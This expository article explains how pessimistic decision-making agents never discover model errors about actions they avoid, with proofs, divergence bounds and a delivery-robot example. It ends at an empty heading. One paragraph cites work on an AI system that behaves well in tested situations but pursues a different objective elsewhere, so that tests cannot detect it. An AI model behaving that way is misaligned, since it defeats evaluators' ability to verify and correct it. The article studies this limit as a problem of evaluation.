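# Model errors that a cautious agent never discovers because it avoids the places where they would show

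## A cautious agent, its models and the data it collects

A pessimistic agent is a decision-making system that keeps several models of its environment and ranks plans by the worst result any of those models predicts. It could be a robot controller or a program that recommends medical treatments. Such agents mostly keep to familiar actions, as their designers intend, but they therefore collect no data about the actions they avoid. If all of an agent's models are wrong about those actions, nothing in its own experience will correct them. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that studies how systems learn behaviour from rewards), statistics and economics have all encountered this problem, often under different names.

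### States, actions, rewards and histories

Reinforcement learning usually describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward (a number that measures how good the result was) and moves to a new state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives two examples. The state can be a robot's sensor readings and the action a motor command, or the state can be a patient's vital signs and the action a choice of treatment. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

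A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) defines it most generally as a map from everything the agent has observed so far to a probability for each action. This definition covers agents that learn, because their actions can depend on the past. For example, a policy might be to try the left door once and go back to it only if it opened.

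Policy and environment together produce a history, the running record of what the agent did and what happened. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, write the probability of a history as a product:

$$P^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{\le t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\;\nu(o_k, r_k \mid h_{<k}, a_k)$$

π is the policy and ν is the environment. a, o and r are the action, observation and reward at step k, and h with the subscript "<k" is everything before that step. The first factor is the probability that the policy chooses the action, and the second is the probability that the environment responds as it did. The product does not include responses to actions the agent did not take.

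On-policy data are the observations that the agent's current policy produces. Off-policy data come from another policy, such as a human's or an earlier system's. The support of a policy is the set of state-action pairs it reaches with positive probability, so on-policy data contain nothing outside this set.

### The max-min rule

An agent rarely knows its environment exactly, and may have to estimate transition probabilities from a limited record of past transitions. Grand-Clément describes a remedy, which is to gather all the models that remain plausible into an uncertainty set, for instance every model whose probabilities lie within some margin of the observed frequencies. The margin can be smaller where the record is longer. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average is likely to be from the true mean. For an action that either succeeds or fails, it implies that the observed success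 rate after 1,000 independent trials lies within about 4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. After 10 trials the margin is about 43 points, and with no trials there is no bound.

The pessimistic policy is the one whose worst expected result over the uncertainty set is highest. If R(π, P) is the expected total reward of policy π in model P, and the script letter stands for the set, the agent solves

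$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; R(\pi, P)$$

This is the max-min rule, which has the form of a game. The agent picks a policy, then an adversary, often called Nature, picks the model in the set that is worst for that policy. The adversary is only a device for the calculation and does not imply that the world is actually hostile to the agent.

Economists arrived at the same rule in a different way. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) begins its account with Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, though they have no evidence that black is rarer. A max-min chooser also prefers red, because the worst model in the set for a bet on black has no black balls in the urn. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler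 provided axioms for the rule in 1989. Robust Markov decision processes, the engineering version, date back to 1973.

Some reasons for building this much caution into a system are statistical. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, consider an agent that must choose among several options using only old records. If it picks the option with the highest average, it may pick one that did well by luck in only two trials. If it instead picks the option whose confidence interval has the highest lower bound, a few lucky results are no longer enough for an option to be chosen. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this principle to larger problems by having the agent lower its value estimate for a state and action more when the data cover them less.

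Caution matters more where experiments can do damage. Jiang and Xie point to clinical trials and online education, where patients and students are part of the environment and an accurate simulator is hard to build. Some damage is permanent, as when an agent enters a trap, a state from which it can never recover the loss. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that in a fully general environment an agent can be sure of eventually learning the best policy only if it explores every finite sequence of actions, including those that lead into traps. They also worry that an agent may find a novel way to a high reward that its designers never intended. Cohen and Hutter, whose pessimistic agent can hand a decision to a mentor, want protection against failures that nobody has specified in advance. A designer can build an agent that avoids new outcomes without having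 to list all the bad ones.

### A corridor and a ramp

Suppose a delivery robot chooses each day between a corridor and a ramp. It has used the corridor for years and succeeds there 80% of the time, but it has never used the ramp. Every model in its uncertainty set has the correct success rate for the corridor, while the rates for the ramp range from 75% to 90% across the models. A successful delivery earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, so the expected reward for a day is the success rate of the chosen route.

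Under the max-min rule, the robot takes the corridor every day, because the corridor's worst value is 0.80 and the ramp's is 0.75. The chance to learn does not change this choice, because under the model that puts the ramp at 75%, each trip up the ramp loses an average of 0.05 of a delivery compared with the corridor, and no later trip makes up the loss.

A pessimistic agent can sometimes learn by trial. Grand-Clément works through a problem with only two possible models, in which the first outcome reveals the true one. The policy with the best worst-case result picks its first action at random and chooses correctly from then on. The ramp example is different because its set of models includes one in which the knowledge would be worthless.

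The ramp's true success rate could also lie outside the range. In case A the ramp succeeds 95% of the time. This is an unseen opportunity, an avoided option that is better than every model in the set predicts. The robot's chance of success each day is 15 percentage points lower than it would be on the ramp, which amounts to about 55 lost deliveries a year. In case B the ramp succeeds only 30% of the time. This is an unseen hazard, an avoided option that is worse than every model in the set predicts. The robot is then right to avoid the ramp, and the error causes no lost deliveries while the corridor stays open. But the robot's operators wrongly think they have a fallback that works at least three times in four.

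In both cases the robot goes down the corridor each day and records about four successes in five. The ramp's success rate does not affect the data, so the two cases produce exactly the same data, and the avoidance looks the same too. Ebtekar and Cohen accept a version of this limitation in their agent, which does not distinguish good novel events from bad ones and therefore gives up some harmless actions along with the dangerous ones. They observe that methods that do separate opportunity from danger in an unknown environment need additional modelling assumptions.

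### When the truth lies outside the set

Misspecification means that the true environment is not in the uncertainty set. Formenti, following the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci, distinguishes it from risk and from ambiguity, and the robot's situation has room for all of them. Risk is the chance that today's trip down the corridor will be one of the 20% that fail. Ambiguity is not knowing where between 75% and 90% the ramp lies, while trusting that it lies there. Misspecification is a ramp at 95% or 30%. (Some authors use the word for something milder. In *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025), it refers to an error in the agent's single best estimate, which the uncertainty set exists to cover.)

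Much of the theory assumes that this problem does not arise. Cohen and Hutter, like Ebtekar and Cohen, assume that the true environment is among the models their agent considers. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, trace this assumption in decision theory to the statistician Abraham Wald and find it questionable. They show that someone who follows the max-min rule gives no weight to models outside the set being considered. Their alternative lets the agent consider outside models too, with a penalty that grows with distance from the set. This makes the agent more careful, but it need not lead the agent to gather more data. With a standard form of the penalty, the values of the corridor and the ramp both fall, but the corridor's value is still higher, so the agent still does not try the ramp.

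Grand-Clément sets the max-min guarantee as an exercise. The pessimistic policy does at least as well as its calculated worst case with a probability no smaller than the probability that the true environment is in the set of models. This is because, if the true environment is one of the models, the policy's real result cannot fall below the minimum over all of them. If the true environment is outside the set, the argument gives no lower bound. In cases A and B the robot happens to get the 80% it was counting on anyway, since its models are right about the corridor, so there is no shortfall to alert anyone to the model errors.

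The robot has never used this ramp, so its own record would support only a range of 0% to 100%. Any narrower range has to come from elsewhere, such as a simulator, the manufacturer's tests, or an assumption that this ramp behaves like other ramps. Cohen and Hutter make a related criticism of earlier work on robust Markov decision processes, which assumes that transition probabilities are roughly known everywhere. To know them everywhere, someone would have to observe every failure state that the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

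Widening the ramp's range to 0–100% would fix the misspecification, since the range would then include both 95% and 30%. But it would also lower the ramp's worst value from 0.75 to zero, giving the robot even less reason to go near the ramp.

### Two failures that look similar

A pessimistic agent can lose out even when its set of models is correct. If the ramp's true success rate is 85%, the robot still never takes it and gives up 5 points a day. But its operators can calculate from the set that avoiding the ramp loses at most 10 points a day (0.90 against 0.80) and that one trial would lower expected success by at most 5 points. They can then decide whether to accept the robot's caution or run a trial. If the set is misspecified, these limits are wrong, and the operators would misjudge the value of a trial as well as the ramp itself. In case A the daily loss is 15 points, more than under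 any model in the set, and in case B a single trial lowers expected success by 50 points, ten times the supposed maximum.

The other failure is an error about a place the agent does visit. Suppose the corridor has deteriorated and trips through it now succeed 60% of the time, while every model still predicts 80%. The set is misspecified here too, but the robot collects evidence of the error every day. Over 100 days the models predict 80 successes, with a standard deviation of 4, and the robot records about 60. Anyone who compares the log with the forecast will see that something is wrong, but someone has to make that comparison. An agent that only shifts weight among the models in its set will learn nothing from the shortfall, because those models all make the same prediction for the corridor.

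The operators have no such comparison for the ramp, and theory so far offers limited help. Steier lists learning from a fixed dataset under misspecification among the field's open problems, because existing guarantees assume that the learner's class of models or value functions contains the correct one. The operators could look for evidence beyond the robot's own log. Another robot may have used the ramp, or this one may have experience of similar slopes. They could also send it up the ramp once, or ask someone who knows the building. Each of these options depends on assumptions that may fail, and a trial exposes the robot to whatever is wrong with the ramp. Can any of them show whether the operators are in case A or case B, and how much risk would it add?

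## Why the agent's own data cannot reveal the error

The robot's corridor log is the same in case A (a 95% ramp) and case B (a 30% ramp), as it is for any two environments that differ only where an agent's policy never goes. It can be proved that the operators therefore cannot tell the two cases apart from the log, however long it is and however they analyse it. If the robot occasionally strays onto the ramp, its log contains some evidence, and the operators can calculate how many trips they would need before they could rely on it.

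### The proof

Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, collect the policy terms of a history's probability into one factor and the environment terms into another:

$$P^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \Pi(h)\,L_{\nu}(h)$$

Π(h) covers the agent's actions, and L(h) covers the environment's responses. Because the policy depends on the environment only through the history, Π(h) is the same in every environment.

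Suppose two environments, ν and ν′, respond with the same probabilities to every action the policy might take in every situation it might reach. Then every history h has the same probability in both. If Π(h) is zero, h has probability zero in both. If Π(h) is positive, the policy can take the first action in h, so both environments give the first response the same probability. If that probability is zero, h is impossible in both. Otherwise, the agent can reach the second step, and the same reasoning applies there and at every later step, so L(h) is the same for ν and ν′.

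A test for model error is any rule that takes the log and decides whether to raise an alarm. It could be a formula, a neural network or an experienced engineer, and it may involve some randomness. If φ(h) is the probability that the test raises the alarm on the log h, its overall alarm rate in ν is

$$\sum_{h} P^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)\,\varphi(h)$$

Every term in this sum has the same value in ν′, so the sum does too. Suppose ν is a world where the ramp succeeds 75% of the time, as one of the robot's models predicts, and ν′ is case B. A test with a 5% rate of false alarms in ν also raises the alarm only 5% of the time in case B, so it misses the error 95% of the time. The two error rates always add up to 1, so the test is no better than raising alarms at random without looking at the log.

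The proof does not require the robot to behave the same way every day. The robot can vary its speed in the corridor, or retrain its controller each night on the latest data. The proof fails only if the robot could produce some log that would lead it to go up the ramp.

The operators cannot reliably estimate the ramp's success rate from the log. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar limit for an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and does badly, where the cause may be the model or the way the agent plans with it. The paper constructs a family of worlds that produce identical records and have the same total loss, c, but in which the planning rule's share of that loss ranges from 0 to c. Any estimate of that share therefore has the same distribution in the world where the share is 0 and in the world where it is c. Its average errors in those two worlds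 add up to at least c, so in one of them the average error is at least c/2. The ramp's success rate could be 30% or 95%, so any estimate based on the log alone must be wrong by at least 32.5 percentage points on average in one of the two cases. No estimate can guarantee a smaller average error than always guessing 62.5%.

Zhu and colleagues also tested this on 400 paired constructions that shared a learned model and a record but differed in one action missing from the record. Attribution from the record alone was correct 50.25% of the time, about the same as guessing. With evidence targeted at the missing action, it was correct every time. They point out that the model can be exact everywhere the agent goes while all the ambiguity lies in actions it has not tried.

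### Why a Bayesian agent does not learn either

A Bayesian agent gives each model a prior weight and multiplies it by the probability that the model assigned to the data. For two models that agree wherever the policy goes, the data multiply both weights by the same number:

$$\frac{w\,L_{\nu}(h)}{w'\,L_{\nu'}(h)} = \frac{w}{w'}$$

Murjani and Patel call this result "frozen posterior odds" and verified it in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Suppose an operator starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the ramp succeeds 75% of the time rather than 30%. After ten years of corridor trips, the odds are still 4 to 1, even though the operator now knows the corridor's success rate very precisely. Murjani and Patel add that frozen odds look the same as slow learning from inside a single run. An operator who sees no movement might reasonably decide to wait for more data, but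 more corridor trips would never change the odds.

A bigger set of models does not solve this. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000, gives some weight to every computable environment, which is about as wide as an uncertainty set can get. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but generally not the value of actions it does not take. One of their proofs relies on this limit. It uses an environment that punishes every departure from a given policy, and that environment keeps its weight as long as the agent follows the policy.

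People who test AI systems can face the same problem, with the system as the unknown environment and the choice of test situations as the policy. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers the hypothesis that a system follows a safety specification everywhere and the alternative that it behaves identically in the tested situations but pursues a different objective elsewhere. Test results are statistically identical under both hypotheses, so they provide no evidence for one over the other.

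### Visiting a place without trying the action

An agent can visit every state and still not discover the error. The proof requires agreement only about the actions the agent takes, so a difference in the effect of any other action can stay hidden in a state that the agent visits every day. For example, the robot may pass the foot of the ramp on each trip without learning anything about the ramp if it never goes up.

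Murjani and Patel give a less obvious example. A freight planner stops using a shipping lane for one period after each late delivery, believing that delays persist. The planner's records cover the lane and many late deliveries, but they include no shipments sent on the lane just after a delay. A model in which delays persist and a model in which they do not therefore make the same predictions for every shipment the planner sends. Sending one shipment on the lane just after a delay would test the planner's belief.

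The proof uses a small maze in which the agent can wait or run. When the agent waits, it sees the cue "left" or "right" at random. In one model, running repeats the first cue the agent saw, and in the other it shows a new random cue. An agent that always waits passes through every state that follows the cue, but nothing it sees changes the odds between the two models. A single run after the first cue would either refute the first model or double the odds in its favour.

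Murjani and Patel also give an algorithm that takes two candidate models and a policy. It either certifies that no amount of data from that policy can separate the models or identifies a state and action that would. Its answers matched an exhaustive check of histories on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried. Earlier guarantees for learning from fixed records assume that the records are informative enough to tell certain states apart. Murjani and Patel found that this assumption failed in three of their four test environments.

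The algorithm can compare two candidates only after someone writes both down. That is easy for the ramp, since the operators can enter a success rate of 30% even though no model in the robot's set includes it. The algorithm would then confirm that the log gives no way to tell 30% from 75%, but the operators would still not know which is true.

### When the robot strays

The proof assumes that the robot never goes up the ramp. In practice a sensor fault or a blocked corridor might send it there occasionally, and its log would then contain some evidence. KL divergence measures how much. For two distributions P and Q, it is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, so it is zero when the two are identical and grows as observations separate them faster. For a trip that succeeds with probability p in one environment and q in the other, it is

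$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

with natural logarithms.

The divergence between two whole histories has a simple form. Take the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The policy terms cancel, which leaves one environment term for each step. Averaging these terms, and grouping together the steps that share a state s and an action a, gives the divergence decomposition:

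$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\pi}_{\nu},P^{\pi}_{\nu'}\big)=\sum_{s,a}\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[N(s,a)\big]\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\nu(\cdot\mid s,a),\,\nu'(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

N(s, a) is the number of times the agent takes action a in state s, so the evidence is the expected number of visits times the divergence per visit, summed over all state-action pairs. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove a version of this result that also holds when the observer decides along the way when to stop, so the operators may read the log every evening and stop as soon as they feel sure. The corridor adds nothing to the sum however often the robot uses it, because the environments behave identically there and the divergence per trip is zero.

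The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber published in 1979, turns this quantity into a limit on every possible test:

$$\Pr(\text{false alarm}) + \Pr(\text{miss}) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$$

Suppose the operators want the two error rates to add up to at most 0.1. The right-hand side must then be 0.1 or less, so the divergence must be at least log 5, or about 1.61.

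The test has to separate the true ramp from every model in the set, and the nearest model is usually the hardest to exclude. In case B, the nearest model predicts 75% and the truth is 30%. The divergence is about 0.43 per trip, so the operators need at least 4 expected trips up the ramp (1.61/0.43, rounded up). In case A, the nearest model predicts 90% and the truth is 95%, so the divergence is only about 0.021 per trip and the minimum is 78 trips. If the robot strays onto the ramp once in 1,000 days, the minimum is 4,000 days in case B and 78,000 days in case A.

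| | Case B (30% ramp, 75% model) | Case A (95% ramp, 90% model) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence per trip | 0.43 | 0.021 |
| Minimum expected trips for summed errors of 0.1 | 4 | 78 |
| Time to reach that minimum at one trip per 1,000 days | 11 years | 214 years |
| Minimum expected trips for 5% false alarms and 5% misses, from a sharper inequality | 7 | 129 |
| Trips that are enough for the best test of fixed length | 12 | about 300 |

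The first two counts are lower bounds. No test can meet the target with fewer trips, but reaching the minimum does not guarantee that a test can meet it. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is fairly loose. When the divergence is zero, it implies only that the error rates add up to at least 0.5, although the proof above shows that they add up to exactly 1. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use a sharper inequality, which gives the fourth row of the table. The last row comes from calculating the error rates directly. In case B, for example, the operators could wait for 12 trips and raise the alarm if at most 6 succeed, which would give a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and a miss rate of 3.9%.

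Even these figures hold only if the ramp stays the same for years and the robot's trips are typical of trips on it. If the robot uses the ramp only when a crowd is blocking the corridor, its record may reflect the effects of the crowd more than those of the ramp.

### Why the opportunity is harder to detect than the hazard

The hazard in case B lies 45 percentage points outside the robot's range of models, compared with only 5 points for the opportunity in case A. For small gaps, the divergence per trip shrinks roughly with the square of the gap, so halving the gap makes the operators wait about four times as long. Zhu and colleagues checked this relationship in simulation by varying only the true advantage of one action over another. The data needed grew as the inverse of the gap raised to the power 2.014, close to the inverse square their theory predicts.

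The gaps differ because the robot is optimistic about a ramp it has never used. Its models range from 75% to 90%, so an opportunity can be at most 10 points better than the best model, while a hazard can be up to 75 points worse than the worst. If the ramp were perfect, the operators would need 22 trips without a failure to exclude the 90% model at the same error level. If it never worked, they would need only two trips. If the models instead ranged from 10% to 25%, the asymmetry would be reversed.

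So hazards are not always easier to find. A ramp at 70% would be a hazard only 5 points outside the range, and detecting it would take at least 262 trips, more than three times the minimum for case A. Rare disasters are even harder to detect. If every model predicts that the robot never falls off the ramp, a single fall would refute them all. But if the robot falls once in 1,000 trips, the operators would need to record 2,302 trips for a 90% chance of seeing a fall.

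These counts also apply only if one stray action is enough to reach the error. If reaching it takes a second mistake, such as a wrong turn at the top of the ramp that the robot makes on one ramp trip in 1,000, the robot gets relevant data once in a million days. Murjani and Patel measured this effect by simulating agents that acted at random in a corridor where only one action at the far end could distinguish two models. After 25 runs, the evidence for the true model averaged about 300 million to 1 (geometric mean) in a corridor of depth two, but about 2.5 to 1 at depth eight. Agents that went straight to the informative action reached about 10¹⁵ to 1 at either depth.

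### What could break the deadlock

The proof also points to possible solutions, because each of its premises can fail. One premise is that all the data come from a policy that never uses the ramp. Records from another robot, or from a porter with a trolley, include histories that this robot would never produce. A deliberate trial up the ramp also produces them, but it puts the robot at risk. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that in some problems a single informative action is enough to identify the environment. It also proves that records from others can mislead even when they cover every action, if they omit something that affected both the choice of action and the result. For instance, the porter may use the ramp only in dry weather and never record the weather.

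The argument also assumes that both environments are possible. An assumption that links the ramp to the corridor can rule one of them out. For example, if the operators know that the robot's success rate depends only on its motor and its load, the corridor log provides information about the ramp. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* that where coverage is missing, the data can only place bounds on the answer, and structural assumptions determine how wide those bounds are.

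The proof also requires that nothing the robot observes depends on the ramp. If it could see from the corridor that other robots were falling off the ramp, cases A and B would no longer produce the same data. Asking a person can have the same effect, because a question is an action and the answer is an observation. A building manager who has pushed trolleys up the ramp for years would probably answer differently in the two cases, but one who has never used it would give the same answer in both, and the odds would stay at 4 to 1.

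## How pessimism protects a false belief

A pessimistic agent avoids places where it has too little data, and avoiding them keeps it from collecting more. More experience elsewhere doesn't end this avoidance and can strengthen it. If a locked gate kept the delivery robot off the ramp, the robot's log would also contain nothing about the ramp, but someone could unlock the gate.

### The lower-confidence rule

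Many pessimistic learners score each action by its average reward so far, minus a penalty that is larger for actions with fewer trials. A simple version of this lower-confidence rule is

$$\text{score}(a) = \hat{\mu}(a) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{N(a)}}$$

The agent scores each action a as μ̂(a) − c/√N(a) and takes the action with the highest score. Here N(a) is the number of times the agent has tried a, μ̂(a) is the average reward over those trials, and c sets the strength of the caution. This way of choosing is a form of the max-min rule, because if the agent treats every mean within c/√N(a) of the observed average as possible, the score is the worst of those means.

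Suppose rewards can take any value from 0 to 1, and c = 1. The agent has tried action X 400 times, with an average reward of 0.8, and action Y four times, with an average of 0.9. An optimistic agent uses the same formula but adds the second term as a bonus.

| | Trials | Average reward | 1/√N | Pessimistic score | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action X | 400 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
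| Action Y | 4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

The pessimistic agent takes X, although Y has the higher average. Y therefore still has four trials and an average of 0.9 at the next decision, so its score stays at 0.40 and the agent avoids it again. But each trial of X shrinks X's penalty. If X keeps averaging 0.8, its score reaches 0.79 after 10,000 trials, so the gap between the two scores widens as the agent gains experience.

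Another 41 trials of Y with an average of 0.9 would raise its score above 0.75, but the agent never makes any of them. It is also slow to return to Y when X gets worse. If X suddenly stopped giving any reward, the agent would choose it 333 more times before X's score fell below 0.40.

The optimistic agent tries Y at once. If Y goes on averaging 0.9, the agent stays with it. If the new trials average only 0.6, Y's average and its bonus both fall, and the agent returns to X after 21 trials. It retries Y now and then as X's own bonus shrinks, but it makes no more than 32 extra trials in all, so it loses at most 6.4 units of reward. If Y is really worth 0.9, the pessimistic agent loses 0.1 units per decision, so it has lost 6.4 units after 64 decisions and keeps losing more. Optimism does better here only because a bad trial of Y loses little reward. If Y could lead into a trap, the agent might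 lose more from a single trial than it could ever gain.

So far the agent's set of models has been correct, since it includes Y's true mean of 0.9. But the same rule can also preserve a misspecified set. Suppose Y's true mean is 0.9 but its first four trials went badly and averaged 0.2. The agent then treats every mean up to 0.7 as possible, and Y is an unseen opportunity. With c = 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of an underestimate large enough to exclude the true mean is at most 13.5% for any one action. Doubling c cuts that limit to about 0.03%. However, as with widening the ramp's range, it also lowers Y's score, which falls from 0.40 to −0.10 in the original example.

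The simple optimistic rule also fails here, because Y's optimistic score is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, below X's 0.85. Standard optimistic algorithms avoid this by letting the bonus grow slowly with the total number of decisions, so every action eventually gets another trial. A penalty that grew the same way would lower Y's score further.

### The case for pessimism

The rule looks much better when the agent cannot collect more data. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's health records, and so cannot check whether a high average was luck. Suppose one action has a true mean of 0.8 and 400 trials, ten worthless actions have a true mean of 0 and one trial each, and each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that a worthless action has the highest average is about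 90%. Under the lower-confidence rule with c = 3, the chance that a worthless action has the highest score is about 0.1%.

Jin and colleagues extend the rule to tasks with many steps, in an algorithm they call pessimistic value iteration. It works backwards from the last step. At each step it uses the data to estimate the value of every action in every state, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the next state. It then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, limits the result to the possible range, and picks the action with the highest value. The penalty has the same form as the bonus that optimistic algorithms use to encourage exploration, but with the opposite sign. In the simplest case it is β/√(N+1), where β plays the role of c.

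Their guarantee is easy to derive for a single decision. Let Γ(a) be the penalty for action a, and suppose that every estimate is within its penalty of the true mean μ(a). Let a* be the best action and â the one the agent picks. Then

$$\mu(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat\mu(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat\mu(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\;\ge\;\mu(a^*)-2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

The outer inequalities hold because no estimate is off by more than its penalty, and the middle one holds because the agent picks the action with the highest score. The agent's choice is therefore worse than the best action by at most twice the best action's penalty, however poor the data on the other actions are. For longer tasks, the limit is twice the total penalty expected under the best policy.

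Jin and colleagues also prove that when rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, no method can do much better with the same data. Their guarantee matches the theoretical limit except for factors that depend on the number of features and steps. They assume only that the data come from the environment in question, not that the data cover every action.

In the example, this guarantee is very useful if X is the best action, because it limits the loss to 0.1. If Y is the best action, the limit is 1.0, which is uninformative because rewards range from 0 to 1 and the loss could never be larger. The theorem protects the agent from being misled by sparse data, but it does not help the agent find a good action that the data barely cover.

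That is acceptable for an agent that must make do with the data it has. Steier notes that an agent learning offline inherits its coverage and can only protect itself against the gaps, whereas an agent that explores builds its own coverage. But an agent that keeps learning after deployment, such as one trained offline and then fine-tuned on its own new experience, can fill the gaps, and its choices determine what data it will have next. The optimality result covers how to use 404 existing trials and does not address which trial to make next.

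The size of the penalty matters less than how much it differs between options. If the agent subtracted 0.5 from both averages, Y would still be ahead, by 0.4 to 0.3. It avoids Y because Y's penalty is ten times X's. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, find something similar for agents that must cope with new situations. They trained neural networks to control a simulated arm mounted at one of four points on a circle, then tested them with the arm at other points. When the training values were equally pessimistic at all four points, performance stayed close to optimal even with pessimism ten times larger than the highest possible return. When the pessimism differed between the points in a way that broke the symmetry of the task, performance was never better than with equal pessimism, and it fell as the pessimism increased. They point out that pessimism in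 offline learning follows the pattern of the data, so it tends to be uneven when the data are.

### A prior that experience cannot correct

An agent can get stuck in this way even without a worst-case rule. AIXI, the idealised Bayesian agent from the previous section, maximises its expected reward over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that a bad choice of starting weights, which they call the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any policy indefinitely.

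The construction starts with an ordinary mixture of environments, ξ, and any computable policy, π. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and V is the expected future reward, scaled to the same range. Leike and Hutter define a new environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, ν pays a reward of 0 forever. They then give ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. (Starting weights in this framework may add up to less than 1.)

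Suppose the agent has followed π so far and has seen the history h. Both environments gave h the same probability, so the posterior weight of ν is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The history cancels out, so this weight is the same after one step as after a million. With ε = 0.01, the agent is always 99% sure that it will lose everything if it departs from π.

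The agent now compares its two options. If it keeps to π, both environments promise the same future, which is worth V under ξ. If it departs, ν pays nothing and ξ pays at most 1, so the expected value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon$$

Following π is therefore the only optimal choice whenever V is greater than ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent will stay with a policy it expects to earn 2% of the maximum reward, even if another policy would actually earn all of it. A single departure from π would settle whether ν is correct, because any observation other than the one ν predicts would reduce ν's weight to zero.

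The proof no longer applies if V, the value the agent expects from π, falls to ε or below. The agent may then depart from π, since it has almost nothing to lose. The belief in ν is therefore most likely to persist when the agent expects a tolerable reward from π. For a robot that succeeds on 80% of its trips down the corridor, V would never come close to ε. If the corridor collapsed, it might, because the failed trips would lower the reward that ξ predicts.

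How much this should worry a designer depends on where the starting weights come from. Leike and Hutter show that such weights exist and describe them as unlucky or adversarial choices, but they do not show that a sensible designer would pick them. They also show that an agent that acts cannot count on the common assurance that enough data will correct a bad prior, because its prior affects which data it collects. For an agent that only predicts a sequence it cannot influence, changing the prior adds only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter suggest that extra exploration or optimism would ease the problem.

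A max-min agent is even easier to trap, because it ignores weights. If ν is in its uncertainty set, the worst result of departing from π is a reward of 0 from then on. The agent will follow π as long as its worst-case reward under π is above zero, even if its designers thought ν had one chance in a billion of being true.

### The hot stove effect

Organisation researchers described a simpler version of the loop long before the work on offline learning. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that ordinary learning can make people and organisations seem to dislike risk and resist change, behaviour usually attributed to personality or culture. Learners repeat what has worked and so stop collecting information about the alternatives. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will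 not sit on a cold one afterwards either.

*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) gives the example of a weekly lecture series. Someone whose first talk happens to be dull may never return, and will go on believing that a good series is boring. If the series is poor but the first talk is excellent, they will probably come back and soon find out the truth. Trying an option tends to correct an overestimate, but a learner who underestimates the option does not try it, and so keeps the false belief.

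Learners who avoid an option after it fails can underestimate it on average, even if they record every result correctly. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and many learners each try it once. Those who succeed try it nine more times, and those who fail never try it again. The first group's estimates of the success rate average 55%, because their first success counts as one of ten trials, while the second group's estimates stay at 0%. The average over all learners is 27.5%, well below the true 50%. If every learner made nine more trials regardless of the first result, the average would be 50%.

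Partial avoidance is enough to cause the bias. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who choose an option less often when they think it is inferior. In the example, if each unlucky learner makes one more trial instead of none, the average estimate rises only to 40%. Occasional returns therefore reduce the bias, but they don't remove it unless learners try an option as often after a low estimate as after a high one.

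The lower-confidence rule makes the problem worse in one respect, because it can lead an agent to avoid an option that has never gone badly. In the hot stove effect, a learner starts avoiding an option only after a bad early experience. Action Y had four good trials, and a learner who compared averages would have kept using it. The pessimistic agent dropped it because four good trials were too few.

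Learners correct an overestimate only if the estimate is high enough to make them try the option. An unseen hazard is an overestimate that is too low for that. In case B, the robot's models put the ramp's success rate at 75% or more when it is really 30%, but the robot still prefers its 80% corridor, so it never discovers the error.

### Experiments with people

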